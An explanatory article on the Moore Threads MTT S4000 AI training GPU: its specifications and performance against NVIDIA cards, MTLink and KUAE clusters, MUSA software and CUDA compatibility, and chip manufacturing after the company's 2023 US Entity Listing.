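# The Moore Threads MTT S4000 AI training GPU

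## The MTT S4000 card and its performance against NVIDIA parts

The MTT S4000 is a data-center graphics processing unit (GPU) for training and running large AI models. The Chinese company Moore Threads announced it on 19 December 2023, two months after the United States put the company on its Entity List, which restricts what American suppliers may sell to it. The card has 48 GB of memory, and Moore Threads sells it mainly as a component of servers and clusters. Its rated speed for AI arithmetic is slightly less than a third of that of the A100, which NVIDIA launched in 2020.

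Zhang Jianzhong founded Moore Threads in 2020 after fourteen years at NVIDIA, where he ran the Greater China business. His co-founder Zhang Yubo had been a GPU architect there. The prospectus for Moore Threads' December 2025 Shanghai listing, *首次公开发行股票并在科创板上市招股说明书*, describes both careers. By then the company had about 1,100 employees, more than three-quarters of them in research and development. It designs what it calls "full-function" GPUs, single chips that handle AI arithmetic, physics simulation, video and the 3D graphics that pure AI accelerators leave out.

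All Moore Threads GPUs are built on MUSA, a name that covers both the hardware architecture and the software for programming it. MUSA had gone through four generations by the time of the company's listing: Sudi in 2021, Chunxiao in 2022, Quyuan in 2023 and Pinghu in 2024. The S4000 belongs to the Quyuan generation.

### What limits a training GPU

Training a neural network means repeatedly running examples through it, measuring the error in its output, and slightly adjusting each of its parameters (the numbers, also called weights, that make up the network) to reduce that error. Nearly all of this work is matrix multiplication. GPUs suit it because they have thousands of simple cores that do the same operation on different numbers at once. AI GPUs also have tensor cores, circuits that multiply whole blocks of a matrix in one instruction.

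The first limit is the arithmetic rate, measured in TFLOPS, or trillions of floating-point operations per second. Datasheets list the peak rate, which the chip would reach only if it never had to wait. The peak depends on the number format. FP32 uses 32 bits per number, FP16 and BF16 use 16, and the integer format INT8 uses 8 (its rate is given in TOPS, since the operations aren't floating-point). On tensor cores, halving the bits per number usually doubles the rate. Most large-model training runs mainly in 16-bit formats, so the FP16 or BF16 figure is the most relevant.

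Training needs far more memory than the weights alone. The usual 16-bit setup takes 16 bytes per parameter: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient (how far and which way to adjust it), and 12 for a full-precision copy of the weight and two running averages. A 48 GB card therefore runs out of memory at 3 billion parameters, before counting any intermediate results, and larger models have to be split across several cards.

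Memory bandwidth, the speed at which data moves between memory and processor, can also limit performance. *Bandwidth, Not FLOPS* (2026), a study of Apple's M6 chip, gives an example. The M6's GPU peaks at 4.38 TFLOPS in FP32 and reads 150 GB/s from main memory, so a program must do 29 operations per byte fetched to keep the arithmetic units busy. A 4,096-point Fourier transform does fewer than four, which caps it at 0.56 TFLOPS, or 13% of the peak. Adding arithmetic units wouldn't make it faster.

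Matrix multiplication can fall on either side of that line. Multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices takes 2*n*³ operations but involves only 3*n*² numbers, or 6*n*² bytes in FP16, so the GPU does *n*/3 operations per byte. Training uses big matrices, so this ratio is high. It is much lower when generating text for a single user. For every new token (a word or a piece of one), the GPU reads each two-byte weight once and does one multiplication and one addition with it, which is one operation per byte.

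### What is on the card

Moore Threads lists the MTT S4000 with 8,192 cores, 128 tensor cores, 48 GB of memory, 768 GB/s of memory bandwidth and a maximum power of 450 W. The card plugs into a server through a 16-lane PCIe 5.0 slot, which carries about 64 GB/s in each direction, and a separate link called MTLink connects it to other cards. It is two slots wide and has no fan, so the server has to blow air through it.

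Moore Threads withheld some details at launch, but the card's memory bus width can be calculated from published figures. Mujtaba's Wccftech launch report, *Moore Threads Unveils MTT S4000 GPU*, lists GDDR6 memory running at 16 gigabits per second on each data pin. The card's memory bandwidth of 768 GB/s equals 6,144 gigabits per second, and dividing by 16 gives 384 pins, or a 384-bit bus. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's biggest Chinese competitor unveils cutting-edge new AI GPUs* gives the same width. GDDR6 is commonly used in gaming cards. The A100 uses HBM, which is stacked beside the processor and connected by a bus thousands of bits wide. This accounts for most of the A100's bandwidth advantage.

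Each core can do one multiplication and one addition per clock cycle, so the 8,192 cores must run at about 1.53 GHz to reach the official 25 TFLOPS in FP32 (25 trillion ÷ (8,192 × 2)). TechPowerUp's hardware database lists 1.5 GHz, which gives 24.6 TFLOPS and rounds to 25. The same entry names the chip as Chunxiao, which contradicts the prospectus. Moore Threads rates the Quyuan chip for up to 1.6 GHz, so the card runs slightly below the chip's maximum.

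The tables in Moore Threads' prospectus strongly suggest that the S4000 card has one chip, although the company's *MTT S4000* product page describes its server as having "eight dual-processor S4000 GPUs". The tables list a single Quyuan chip with 8,192 cores, 128 tensor cores, up to 48 GB of memory and 768 GB/s of memory bandwidth, which match the card's figures. When a card has two chips, Moore Threads evidently adds their figures together. The older S2000 card is listed with 4,096 cores and 32 GB, while its Sudi chip has 2,048 cores and at most 16 GB. "Dual-processor" may be a garbled reference to a server with two CPUs.

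The S4000 has a full graphics pipeline, which is unusual for a training card. It has four DisplayPort outputs, supports the main graphics interfaces such as DirectX and Vulkan, and can decode 96 high-definition video streams at once and encode 48. The A100 and H100 have no display outputs. These features appeal to customers who want to render cloud games and fine-tune models on the same card. However, the 512 texture units and the rest of the graphics pipeline take up chip area that could have held more tensor cores, which is a drawback for customers who only train models.

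Quyuan was much better suited to AI than Chunxiao, the generation before it. The Chunxiao-based S3000 ran FP16 at 15.5 TFLOPS, no faster than FP32, and did not support BF16. The Quyuan-based S4000 runs both 16-bit formats at more than six times that rate. It lacks FP8, the 8-bit floating-point format that NVIDIA introduced with the H100.

### 100 or 200 TFLOPS in FP16

Launch reports disagree by a factor of two on the card's FP16 and BF16 throughput, the number that matters most for training. TechPowerUp's *Moore Threads Launches MTT S4000 48 GB GPU for AI Training/Inference* (2023) gives up to 200 TFLOPS, while Mujtaba, attributing the figures to the company, gives 100. The English product page lists FP16, FP32, TF32 and INT8 only as "Supported", without figures.

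The lower figure, 98 TFLOPS, is right. Moore Threads gave it in its prospectus, for which it is legally answerable. It also fits the other launch figures, 50 TFLOPS in TF32 (a shortened form of FP32 for tensor cores) and 200 TOPS in INT8. With FP16 at about 100, the rate doubles at each step, as is usual, whereas an FP16 figure of 200 would leave INT8 with no gain. Sparsity does not explain the higher number. NVIDIA often quotes a second, doubled rate for matrices in which half the weights are zero, but on that basis the INT8 figure would have been 400.

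The 98 TFLOPS figure for FP16 can be derived if each of the 128 tensor cores does 512 operations per clock cycle, which gives 98.3 TFLOPS at 1.5 GHz. The prospectus figures for TF32 and INT8 are half and double that, at 49 TFLOPS and 196 TOPS. The launch figure of 100 TFLOPS was rounded up.

### Against the A100, A800, H100 and H20

The A800 was a version of the A100 with slower links between cards, which NVIDIA made for China until US export rules stopped its sale there in October 2023. NVIDIA responded to those rules with the H20, a relative of the H100 with most of the computing power removed but fast memory retained. The table gives Moore Threads' ratings for the S4000 and NVIDIA's ratings for the other cards. NVIDIA's figures are for the server-module versions and exclude the doubling for sparse matrices. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

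| Card | FP16 (TFLOPS) | Memory | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Max. power (W) | FP16 operations per byte at peak | Ceiling for a 13-billion-parameter model (tokens/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTT S4000 | 98 | 48 GB | 0.77 | 450 | 128 | 30 |
| A100 | 312 | 80 GB | 2.0 | 400 | 156 | 77 |
| A800 | 312 | 80 GB | 2.0 | 400 | 156 | 77 |
| H100 | 989 | 80 GB | 3.35 | 700 | 295 | 129 |
| H20 | 148 | 96 GB | 4.0 | 400 | 37 | 154 |

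The S4000 has about a third of the A100's arithmetic throughput and memory bandwidth, but its power draw is not proportionally lower. The A100 does about three and a half times as much FP16 arithmetic per watt.

By the usual rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token of text. Training a 13-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens therefore takes 7.8 × 10²² operations, which would take 25 years on one S4000 at its peak speed and 8 years on one A100 at its peak. Real times are longer because no card sustains its peak. The data structures used in training this model occupy 208 GB, so they need at least five S4000s or three A100s before anything else goes into memory.

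The H20 was the NVIDIA part that Chinese buyers could legally get after the rules changed. It is only one and a half times as fast as the S4000 in FP16 arithmetic, but it has more than five times the bandwidth. Buyers therefore had some reason to consider the S4000 for training, but much less if they mostly wanted to serve a finished model to users.

FP32 rates are a poor guide to how quickly a card will train large models, which do most of their training on tensor cores in 16 bits or fewer. Tom's Hardware placed the S4000 above NVIDIA's Turing server cards of 2018 and below the Ampere generation, which includes the A100. That ranking holds for tensor arithmetic, but in ordinary FP32 the S4000's 25 TFLOPS beats the A100's 19.5. In its prospectus, Moore Threads compares the S4000's successor, the S5000, with NVIDIA's B200 and H100 in a table that gives only FP32 rates. The S5000 is listed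 at 32 TFLOPS and the H100 at 67. Another table in the prospectus adds the A100, which comes out behind the S5000.

### Generating text with a 13-billion-parameter model

A model with 13 billion parameters has 26 GB of weights in FP16, so it fits on one S4000. Generating text for a single user requires reading all 26 GB from memory for every token, which limits the S4000, with its 768 GB/s of bandwidth, to about 30 tokens a second, compared with 77 for the A100. At 30 tokens a second, the S4000 does less than 0.8 TFLOPS of arithmetic, under 1% of its peak, so doubling that peak to 200 TFLOPS in FP16 would not make it faster.

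The actual ceiling is slightly lower, because the GPU also reads back a cache of its earlier work on the conversation. For a model shaped like Meta's Llama 2 13B, the cache takes about 0.8 MB per token. After 2,000 tokens, that adds 1.6 GB to each pass and lowers the S4000's limit to about 28 tokens per second. Storing the weights in INT8 halves the data read for them and nearly doubles the ceiling, usually with a small loss of quality. Serving many users together also raises total throughput, because one pass through the weights produces a token for each user. The 22 GB left over on the card can hold a couple of dozen caches of around a thousand tokens each.

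*MegaOps* (2026), a paper on faster text generation, counts memory traffic the same way, as weights plus cache, on NVIDIA's A100 and L40. With larger models, the widely used serving program vLLM already used so much of the achievable bandwidth that there was little room for improvement. The A100's figure of 77 is therefore a fair guide to what a user might approach in practice. There is no comparable measurement for the S4000's figure of 30.

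### Measured speed

Few measurements of the card are available. The best one for arithmetic comes from *MTT S4000 GEMM 优化全实现* (2026), a post on Moore Threads' own blog about optimizing FP16 matrix multiplication on the card. Its baseline is muBLAS, Moore Threads' mathematics library, which reached about 86 TFLOPS. That is a healthy 88% of the rated 98 TFLOPS, and it fits a 98 TFLOPS card much better than a 200 TFLOPS one.

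The author's own code began at 3.6 TFLOPS and ended at 53.6. The largest single jump, from 10.7 to 26.3 TFLOPS, came from giving the tensor cores 32 × 32 blocks instead of the 16 × 16 blocks customary on NVIDIA hardware. GPU threads run in fixed groups, 32 at a time on NVIDIA hardware and 128 on the S4000, so the smaller blocks left 96 of every 128 threads idle. The test slightly inflated the final result because it used the same matrices each time, which let the program skip a preparation step after the first run. The code still reached only 62% of the library's speed, so the post's closing suggestion that such code can rival general libraries seems overstated.

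D-Robotics (2026) measured 691 TFLOPS in FP16 on an H100, 70% of that card's peak. This is eight times the 86 TFLOPS that muBLAS reached on the S4000, while the H100's rated peak is ten times the S4000's. The measured ratio is rough at best, because the two tests used different software and probably different matrix sizes.

No independent laboratory appears to have published a benchmark of the S4000 beside a named NVIDIA card. One outside user rented S4000s from a cloud service and published tests in *摩尔线程S4000国产信创计算卡性能实战*, but they concern traffic between cards. Independent comparisons matter because, as Mujtaba pointed out at launch, the company's earlier gaming cards had disappointed in use after strong claims on paper. Tom's Hardware's *China-made Moore Threads AI GPUs used for three billion parameter LLM training* has the closest available comparison, reporting that a cluster of S4000s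 came third in a speed ranking, ahead of several NVIDIA clusters. The NVIDIA models were not named, so the ranking can't be used to calculate the relative speed of individual cards.

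## How the cards are joined and programmed: MTLink, KUAE clusters and MUSA software

Training a 70-billion-parameter model takes 1.12 TB of memory at the usual 16 bytes per parameter, which includes the two running averages kept by Adam, the most common method for adjusting the weights. Holding that much data takes at least 24 S4000s, at 48 GB each, before counting any intermediate results. Cards that share a model must constantly exchange results, so a cluster's speed depends on its links and software as well as its chips.

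### Splitting a model across cards

Tensor parallelism splits every weight matrix across the cards, so each card computes only part of each layer's result. The cards must add their partial results together before any of them can continue. They do this four times per layer, twice in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass.

Pipeline parallelism gives each group of cards a run of consecutive layers. Each group passes on only the output of its last layer, so little data moves between groups, but the later groups are idle until the first results arrive. Data parallelism copies the whole arrangement and feeds each copy different text. The copies exchange gradients once per training step so that they all update their weights in the same way.

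Large training runs usually combine all of these. For a model shaped like Meta's Llama 2 70B, with 80 layers and 8,192 numbers per token passing between them, one sensible S4000 layout puts 20 layers on each of four eight-card servers and splits every matrix across the server's eight cards. Each of the 32 cards then holds 35 GB of weights, gradients and optimizer data, which leaves 13 GB for everything else. A 1,000-card cluster can hold 31 copies of the model in this layout. The table gives the calculated traffic for this layout.

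| Split | What the cards exchange | Data each card sends | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor | Partial results in every layer | 9.4 GB | Every 4,096-token passage |
| Pipeline | Output at the edge of each group of layers | At most 0.13 GB | Every 4,096-token passage |
| Data | Gradients | 8.5 GB | Every training step |

A training step typically covers millions of tokens. In a 4-million-token step, each copy of the model processes about 32 passages, so each card sends about 300 GB for tensor parallelism, about 35 times as much as for data parallelism. The pipeline adds little traffic but leaves each card idle for about 9% of the step.

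### MTLink and the eight-card server

MTLink is meant to carry the tensor-parallel traffic. Quyuan was the first Moore Threads chip generation with such a link; the prospectus lists none for Sudi or Chunxiao. Bridges join two, four or eight S4000s, and Moore Threads rates the connection at up to 240 GB/s. NVIDIA's equivalent, NVLink, runs at 600 GB/s on the A100 and 900 GB/s on the H100.

Tom's Hardware suggested at launch that a weaker GPU would have no use for NVLink's speed, and the ratios of bandwidth to computing power support this. The S4000 has 2.4 GB/s of link bandwidth for each TFLOPS of FP16 arithmetic, compared with 1.9 for the A100 and 0.9 for the H100. If MTLink's 240 GB/s counts both directions together, as NVIDIA's figures do, a card can send 120 GB/s and needs about 0.08 seconds to send its 9.4 GB. The server needs at least 0.55 seconds to do the arithmetic for the same passage.

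The MCCX D800 X1 server holds eight S4000s, two 32-core Intel Xeon processors and 1 TB of system memory, and is rated at 6,000 W. Moore Threads' *MCCX D800 X1* lists the connection between cards as "MT-Link 1.0 + PCIe Gen5 P2P". This suggests that some pairs of cards have no direct MTLink connection and communicate through their PCIe slots, at roughly half the speed. NVIDIA's eight-card A100 servers use switch chips to give every pair the full NVLink rate.

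Data moves much more slowly between servers than within one. Each D800 X1 has two 200-gigabit network ports for cluster traffic, for a total of 50 GB/s, or 6.25 GB/s per card. If the eight cards that share each matrix were in eight different servers, they would need 1.5 seconds to exchange the data that MTLink moves in 0.08 seconds, almost three times as long as the arithmetic takes. Tensor parallelism therefore has to stay inside the server. The gradients can cross the network without much trouble because they take about 1.4 seconds in a step that needs at least 17 seconds of arithmetic, and part of the transfer can overlap with the calculation.

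NVIDIA's A100 server has eight such ports, giving it four times the network bandwidth of the S4000 server and about three times the arithmetic throughput. Moore Threads increased the bandwidth in its KUAE2 cluster, which uses the later S5000 and provides 400 gigabits per second for each GPU, eight times the S4000's share. The company also enlarged the group of closely connected cards. TechNode's *Moore Threads packs 256 GPUs into its MTT C256 system* (2026) describes a two-rack system that connects 256 GPUs in one such group.

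Moore Threads' product page lists NVIDIA's ConnectX-7 among the D800 X1's network adapters. The company's prospectus describes the adapters and processors only as "generic brand".

### From 1,000 cards to 10,000

KUAE is the cluster that Moore Threads builds from these servers, and it includes the network, storage and management software. The standard version has 125 servers and 1,000 cards. The servers alone draw 750 kW at rated power. The network supports RDMA, which lets one machine write into another's memory without involving the processors. The KUAE Platform software allocates and monitors the hardware, and KUAE ModelStudio provides training frameworks and ready-made models.

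With this many cards, failures are routine. The copies of the model depend on each other's gradients, so one failed card can halt training. Clusters therefore regularly save a checkpoint from which training can resume. TechPowerUp reports that KUAE saves a checkpoint in under two minutes while training continues. For a 70-billion-parameter model, the weights and optimizer data total 980 GB, so they would have to be written to storage at about 8 GB/s, a modest rate for 125 servers.

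At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2024, Moore Threads announced that KUAE could grow to 10,000 cards. According to Laoyaoba (2024), it also exhibited the S4000 and the D800 there. TMTPost's *Moore Threads Upgrades KUAE Intelligent Computing Center to Support AI Power* (2024) gives the goal as "petaFLOPS-level" computing. This must be a mistake, since two D800 servers already exceed one petaFLOPS (1,000 TFLOPS) and 10,000 S4000s would have a peak of 980 petaFLOPS.

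Tom's Hardware's *Chinese GPU maker Moore Threads' MTLink fabric tech challenges Nvidia's NVLink* cautioned that the real performance of such a cluster was unknown, and it probably still is for the S4000. The prospectus associates Quyuan with thousand-card clusters and cites 10,240 GPUs only for KUAE2. The 10,000-card cluster that Moore Threads (2026) says is in service also uses the S5000.

### The 33-day training claim

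Moore Threads said at launch that a 1,000-card KUAE cluster could train the 70-billion-parameter Aquila2 in 33 days and a 130-billion-parameter model in 56. Aquila2 is a family of bilingual models from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. These times are hard to interpret without the amount of training text, which TechPowerUp gives as "200 billion training data", presumably meaning tokens.

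That is enough to calculate the cluster's model FLOPs utilization (MFU), the share of its peak arithmetic that goes into calculations the model needs. The rule of six operations per parameter per token, which Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *MegaScale*, also use, gives the work required. Thirty-three days is 2.85 million seconds, and each card peaks at 98 TFLOPS:

MFU = (6 × 70 billion × 200 billion) ÷ (1,000 × 98 trillion × 2.85 million) ≈ 30%

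The same calculation for the 130-billion-parameter model gives 33%. The two results are close enough to suggest that "200 billion" means tokens and applies to both models. At full utilization, the cluster would process about 670 billion tokens in 33 days.

A utilization of 30% is believable but not especially good. In its prospectus, Moore Threads puts the industry average at 35%. CTyun, China Telecom's cloud service, reports 44% for training the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on 1,152 of Huawei's Ascend processors. Moore Threads says it has reached 60% with the S5000, but in the prospectus it attributes this partly to FP8, which the S4000 lacks.

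The claimed 33 days is for a short training run by the standards of the time. Its 200 billion tokens come to about three per parameter, whereas Meta trained Llama 2 70B on 2 trillion tokens. At the claimed speed, the S4000 cluster would need 330 days to process that many.

The figures also look more like projections than records of finished runs, since TechPowerUp writes that the models "can complete training" in the stated times. *Aquila2 Technical Report* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the Aquila2 family as having models of 7, 34 and 70 billion parameters, so the 130-billion-parameter example came from somewhere else.

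### Why 91% scaling can go with 30% utilization

Moore Threads also claims a "linear speedup ratio" of 91% for a thousand-card cluster. This is scaling efficiency, the cluster's speed divided by the speed that perfect scaling from a smaller group of cards would give. The significance of the figure depends heavily on the size of that smaller group, which the company doesn't give on its product page. The page mentions clusters of 64 to 1,024 cards, and if 64 was the starting point, then 16 times as many cards ran about 14.6 times as fast. The same 91% would be more impressive if the starting point was a single eight-card server, because the smaller group would not have used the network.

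CTyun's report presents such results more clearly because it gives its baseline, about 1,000 cards, and lists utilization separately from scaling efficiency for each larger cluster.

Scaling efficiency doesn't measure how well the smaller group used its hardware. If the 30% utilization estimate and the 91% scaling claim are both correct, the smaller group ran at about 33% utilization. Most of the loss was therefore already present in that group, and growing to 1,000 cards lowered utilization by only about three more points.

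Some of it probably comes from the S4000's small memory. With 13 GB free per card, the software may have to discard intermediate results during the forward pass and recalculate them during the backward pass. Doing this for every layer raises the work from six operations per parameter per token to eight. MFU doesn't count the repeated work, so hardware running at 40% of its peak arithmetic rate has an MFU of only 30%. This overhead is the same on 64 cards as on 1,000, so it doesn't affect scaling efficiency. Exchanges inside the server also take about the same share of time at either size.

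Slower cards make high scaling efficiency easier to reach. Suppose a training step takes 20 seconds of arithmetic and 2 seconds of waiting for the network, for an efficiency of 91%. With cards half as fast, the arithmetic takes 40 seconds, the wait is still 2 seconds, and efficiency rises to 95%. KUAE's 91% figure is decent evidence that its network suits the S4000, but a buyer needs the utilization to estimate how long training will take.

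### A completed run: MT-infini-3B

The clearest public example of a model trained on S4000s is MT-infini-3B, a 3-billion-parameter language model that Moore Threads developed with the Chinese company Infinigence AI in 2024. Tom's Hardware, citing the Chinese site cnBeta, reports that training on the thousand-card KUAE cluster took 13.2 days and ran without faults or interruptions. This run produced the third-place speed ranking against unnamed NVIDIA hardware.

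Tom's Hardware gives no token count, so the run's utilization can't be calculated. At peak speed, 1,000 cards could train a model of this size on at most 6.2 trillion tokens in 13.2 days. At 30% utilization, the total would be about 1.9 trillion, which would be a substantial training run for a small model.

Almost two weeks without a failure is a good result for a new cluster, but training a 3-billion-parameter model is an easy test of the links between cards. The model's weights, gradients and optimizer states take up 48 GB, which just fills one card. Spreading the optimizer states across several cards leaves enough room for everything else, so the model doesn't need tensor parallelism, the most demanding use of MTLink. The run is therefore better evidence that the cluster is stable than that it can train a 70-billion-parameter model.

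### From PyTorch to the chip

Most researchers write their models in PyTorch, an open-source framework developed mainly around NVIDIA hardware. Moore Threads connects PyTorch to its GPUs with a plugin, torch_musa, which uses an interface that PyTorch provides for outside hardware. Users select a "musa" device instead of a "cuda" one, and most of the remaining code can stay the same. According to the prospectus, Moore Threads built the plugin on PyTorch 2.0 and reuses much of PyTorch's CUDA code, so it doesn't have to write every operation from scratch.

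When a PyTorch program multiplies two matrices on an S4000, torch_musa passes the request to a library of GPU routines. MuBLAS handles general matrix arithmetic and muDNN covers common neural network operations, like NVIDIA's cuBLAS and cuDNN. The driver then sends the work to the chip. If the result must be combined with results on other cards, a communication library called MCCL moves the data over MTLink, PCIe or the network.

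When the libraries lack an operation, programmers can write a kernel, a small program that runs on the GPU. They write it in a language close to CUDA's version of C++, and Moore Threads' compiler turns it into instructions for the company's chips. The compiler builds on LLVM, an open-source toolkit that many other compilers use. A single driver supports both AI and graphics, and it works with Windows, several Chinese versions of Linux, and processors from Intel, AMD and Chinese manufacturers.

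Training across many cards requires another layer of software to divide the model and schedule data exchanges between them. Moore Threads lists support for common frameworks, including Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed. It has also released adapted versions of two NVIDIA packages as MT-MegatronLM and MT-TransformerEngine. Ijiwei reports that they rely on muDNN and MCCL and can return to a recent stable point after a training fault. Their main selling point is FP8 training, which the S4000 can't use.

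### How compatible MUSA is with CUDA

The S4000's product page calls Moore Threads' training platform "fully compatible with CUDA and PyTorch". At launch, TechPowerUp relayed a claim that MUSIFY, the company's conversion tool, moves CUDA programs to MUSA at "zero cost", and took this to mean no loss of performance. The prospectus claims less, saying that the company's programming model cuts porting work by 90% and keeps hardware utilization above 90%.

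MUSIFY replaces the CUDA function names in source code with their MUSA counterparts. For example, it changes cudaMalloc, which allocates GPU memory, to musaMalloc. The programmer then compiles the result for Moore Threads hardware. This works well for ordinary code because MUSA closely copies CUDA's structure. MUSIFY can't convert software that exists only in compiled form, and programmers have to rewrite by hand any passages in NVIDIA's low-level assembly language and any code that calls an NVIDIA library with no MUSA equivalent.

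A converted program can give correct answers but run slowly because it is still tuned for NVIDIA's chips. Many CUDA kernels are written for NVIDIA's thread groups, which are a quarter the size of the S4000's. In an example on Moore Threads' own blog, adapting matrix-multiplication code to the larger groups more than doubled its speed, which renaming functions would not have done. Users whose programs call only muBLAS and muDNN have little of this work to do, because Moore Threads has already tuned those libraries, but users with many kernels of their own have much more.

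Moore Threads' researchers have since tried to automate kernel writing. Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MusaCoder*, trained language models to read a PyTorch program and write an equivalent kernel from scratch, in either CUDA or MUSA. Their test system compiles each kernel, compares its output with PyTorch's on random inputs, and measures its speed. Code scores −1 if it fails to run or if it calls PyTorch's ready-made routines. Partly correct code scores between −0.5 and 0. Fully correct code scores 1, plus a bonus if it is faster than PyTorch.

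The larger model, with 27 billion parameters, beat Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, two leading models at the time, in correctness and speed. The tests were KernelBench, a public collection of kernel-writing tasks, and a MUSA version of it. Moore Threads has published the model's weights, so outsiders can check the result.

The researchers trained MusaCoder on Moore Threads GPUs, but by 2026 the S5000 had become the company's main training card, so the work is not evidence of what the S4000 can do. It is more useful as evidence about compatibility. Cheng and colleagues call the manual work of moving new operations between platforms and optimizing them a major challenge, and note that code to learn from and reliable testing tools are scarce outside CUDA. These difficulties are hard to reconcile with the claim of "zero cost" migration made two and a half years earlier.

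## Manufacturing after the US Entity Listing

Moore Threads designs its chips but relies on a foundry to make them and another contractor to package and test them. The US Entity Listing cut Moore Threads off from foreign foundries two months before the company announced the S4000, and it is still uncertain who made the card's chip.

### What the listing prohibits

The US Commerce Department added 13 Chinese companies, including Moore Threads, to the Entity List on 17 October 2023. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Entity List Additions* (2023) states that they were listed for developing advanced computing chips, which it argues could provide AI capabilities for weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and high-tech surveillance. The department did not accuse Moore Threads of any particular sale to the Chinese military.

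Three of the 13 companies added to the US Entity List are Moore Threads companies, in Beijing, Chengdu and Shanghai. Moore Threads also owns stakes in two others, Light Cloud and Superburning Semiconductor. Most of the rest belong to Biren, a rival Chinese GPU designer.

Anyone supplying these companies with goods or technology subject to US export rules needs a license, and the Bureau of Industry and Security reviews applications under a "presumption of denial". The entries also have a "footnote 4" designation, which applies a version of the foreign direct product rule. Under it, a chip made in Taiwan is subject to US controls if the chip, or essential equipment in the factory that made it, is the direct product of certain US technology or software. Nearly all advanced foundries use American machines, so the rule covers practically any chip that a foreign foundry could make for Moore Threads.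 The rule also covers goods that go into products a listed company has ordered, so buying through an intermediary doesn't avoid it.

Chinese foundries legally need a license too, because the rule applies to transfers within China and SMIC, the country's largest foundry, also uses American machines. But the US government has much less power over a Chinese foundry serving a Chinese customer, especially as SMIC has itself been on the Entity List since 2020.

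### What happens to a chip already designed

A chip design is specific to one foundry's process. Engineers lay out the transistors according to that foundry's rules and license ready-made blocks, such as memory interfaces, built for that process. Switching foundries means redoing the layout, replacing those blocks, buying new masks and repeating the trial production that shows whether the chip works. On an advanced process, this can easily take a year and cost tens of millions of dollars.

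The US rule exempted only shipments already aboard a carrier on 17 October, which could proceed without a new license until mid-November. Wafers still at the foundry needed a license, even if Moore Threads had paid for them.

Moore Threads wrote off about 45 million yuan ($6 million) of advance payments, mainly to overseas chip suppliers that could no longer deliver. It also wrote off 3.9 million yuan of production equipment left at suppliers that had stopped working with it. These sums are small compared with the 420 million yuan it spent with its main wafer supplier in 2022 and 2023, so the company had probably received most of what it had paid for. The write-offs would not include canceled orders that it had not yet paid for.

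The listing also restricts Moore Threads' access to licensed designs and development tools containing US technology, according to CITIC Securities, the sponsor of the company's share sale. In 2023, two suppliers sold the company 136 million yuan of simulation tools and licensed designs, but neither was among its five largest suppliers in 2024 or the first half of 2025. A different supplier sold it 29 million yuan of chip-design software in the first half of 2025.

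### Who made the S4000's chip

Moore Threads' earlier GPUs used a 12 nm process, according to press reports. Process names like "12 nm" no longer describe a physical measurement, but a smaller number generally means a newer process with denser, more efficient circuits.

The most specific claim about the S4000's manufacturing, from the online hardware database EvoKernel, is no more than a guess. EvoKernel's entry lists the process as "7nm-class" at SMIC but labels this a community estimate. It cites the S4000 product page, whose English version doesn't mention a foundry or process. The entry also wrongly dates the card to 2024 instead of 2023 and gives each card 200 gigabits per second of network bandwidth, four times its share in Moore Threads' own server.

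The card's performance doesn't require a 7 nm process. NVIDIA's V100, which TSMC made on a 12 nm process from 2017, reaches 125 TFLOPS in FP16 at 300 W, compared with 98 TFLOPS at 450 W for the S4000. The S4000 could therefore be a 12 nm chip, but a less efficient design on a newer process could give the same figures.

The prospectus is better evidence, although it identifies Moore Threads' chip suppliers only by code. "Supplier L" was the largest, selling the company wafers and tape-out services worth 289 million yuan in 2022 and 131 million yuan in 2023. The two companies signed their foundry agreement in November 2020. Its English title, "Master Engagement Agreement", is a slight hint that L is foreign. L was no longer among the five largest suppliers in 2024, and Moore Threads lists the agreement as completed, while its 2021 packaging and testing contract was still running.

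This would fit a foreign foundry having stopped work after the Entity Listing, but a Chinese supplier might also have stopped, perhaps to protect its own access to American machines.

The timing of the development work also makes L the most likely supplier of the S4000's first Quyuan chips. Moore Threads spent 685 million yuan on Quyuan in 2022 and 2023, about 90% of the project's total through mid-2025, and spending was highest in 2022. The company must therefore have chosen a process well before October 2023, while L was its main source of wafers. L's identity and process remain unknown. L could be TSMC or a design-services firm that buys wafers from a foundry and resells them.

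### Whether earlier stock could have supplied the first cards

If Moore Threads had working S4000s when it announced the card, their chips almost certainly came from wafers started before the Entity Listing. The announcement came only 63 days after the listing, and making a wafer on an advanced process takes roughly three months, not counting packaging and testing.

Existing stock could have lasted well beyond the launch, because even a large cluster takes few wafers. If the chip measures 600 mm², a plausible size for a data-center GPU, about 90 would fit on a standard wafer. If half of them worked, 23 wafers would supply a 1,000-card cluster. At about 70,000 yuan per wafer, a rough price for a 7 nm process, a tenth of what Moore Threads paid L in 2023 would have bought nearly 190 wafers, enough for more than 8,000 cards.

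The accounts are consistent with such a stockpile but can't confirm it. At the end of 2023, Moore Threads held 275 million yuan of inventory, including 158 million of unfinished goods, but it doesn't break these figures down by chip. In 2024, it sold 56 server-class boards for every 100 it made. In the first half of 2025, it sold 140 for every 100, drawing on stock. Moore Threads kept making boards after the Entity Listing, but a board assembled in 2024 could have used a chip made in 2023.

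Some chips may have been newly made. Packaging and testing costs more than doubled in 2024, and unfinished goods rose to 260 million yuan by year-end. These increases could reflect new wafers, but the wafers may have been for the newer Pinghu chips rather than the S4000.

### Purchasing after the listing

Moore Threads' purchasing changed greatly after 2023. The table's figures are in millions of yuan, except in the last row. Raw materials include servers and network equipment as well as wafers.

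| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | First half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw materials | 295 | 182 | 521 | 81 |
| Tape-outs and technical services | 131 | 115 | 386 | 70 |
| Outsourced processing, mainly packaging and testing | 73 | 22 | 54 | 6 |
| All purchases | 856 | 686 | 1,304 | 315 |
| Prepayments to suppliers at end of period | 48 | 76 | 567 | 1,135 |
| Share of purchases from related parties | 1.20% | 6.64% | 36.36% | 27.51% |

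"Supplier S2" accounted for 803 million yuan, or 71%, of the prepayments in mid-2025. A close relative of founder Zhang Jianzhong's wife controls both S2 and its sister company S1. Moore Threads signed a production agreement with S2 in December 2023, the month it announced the S4000. In 2024, it bought 377 million yuan of "raw materials, assets and services" from the S1 group.

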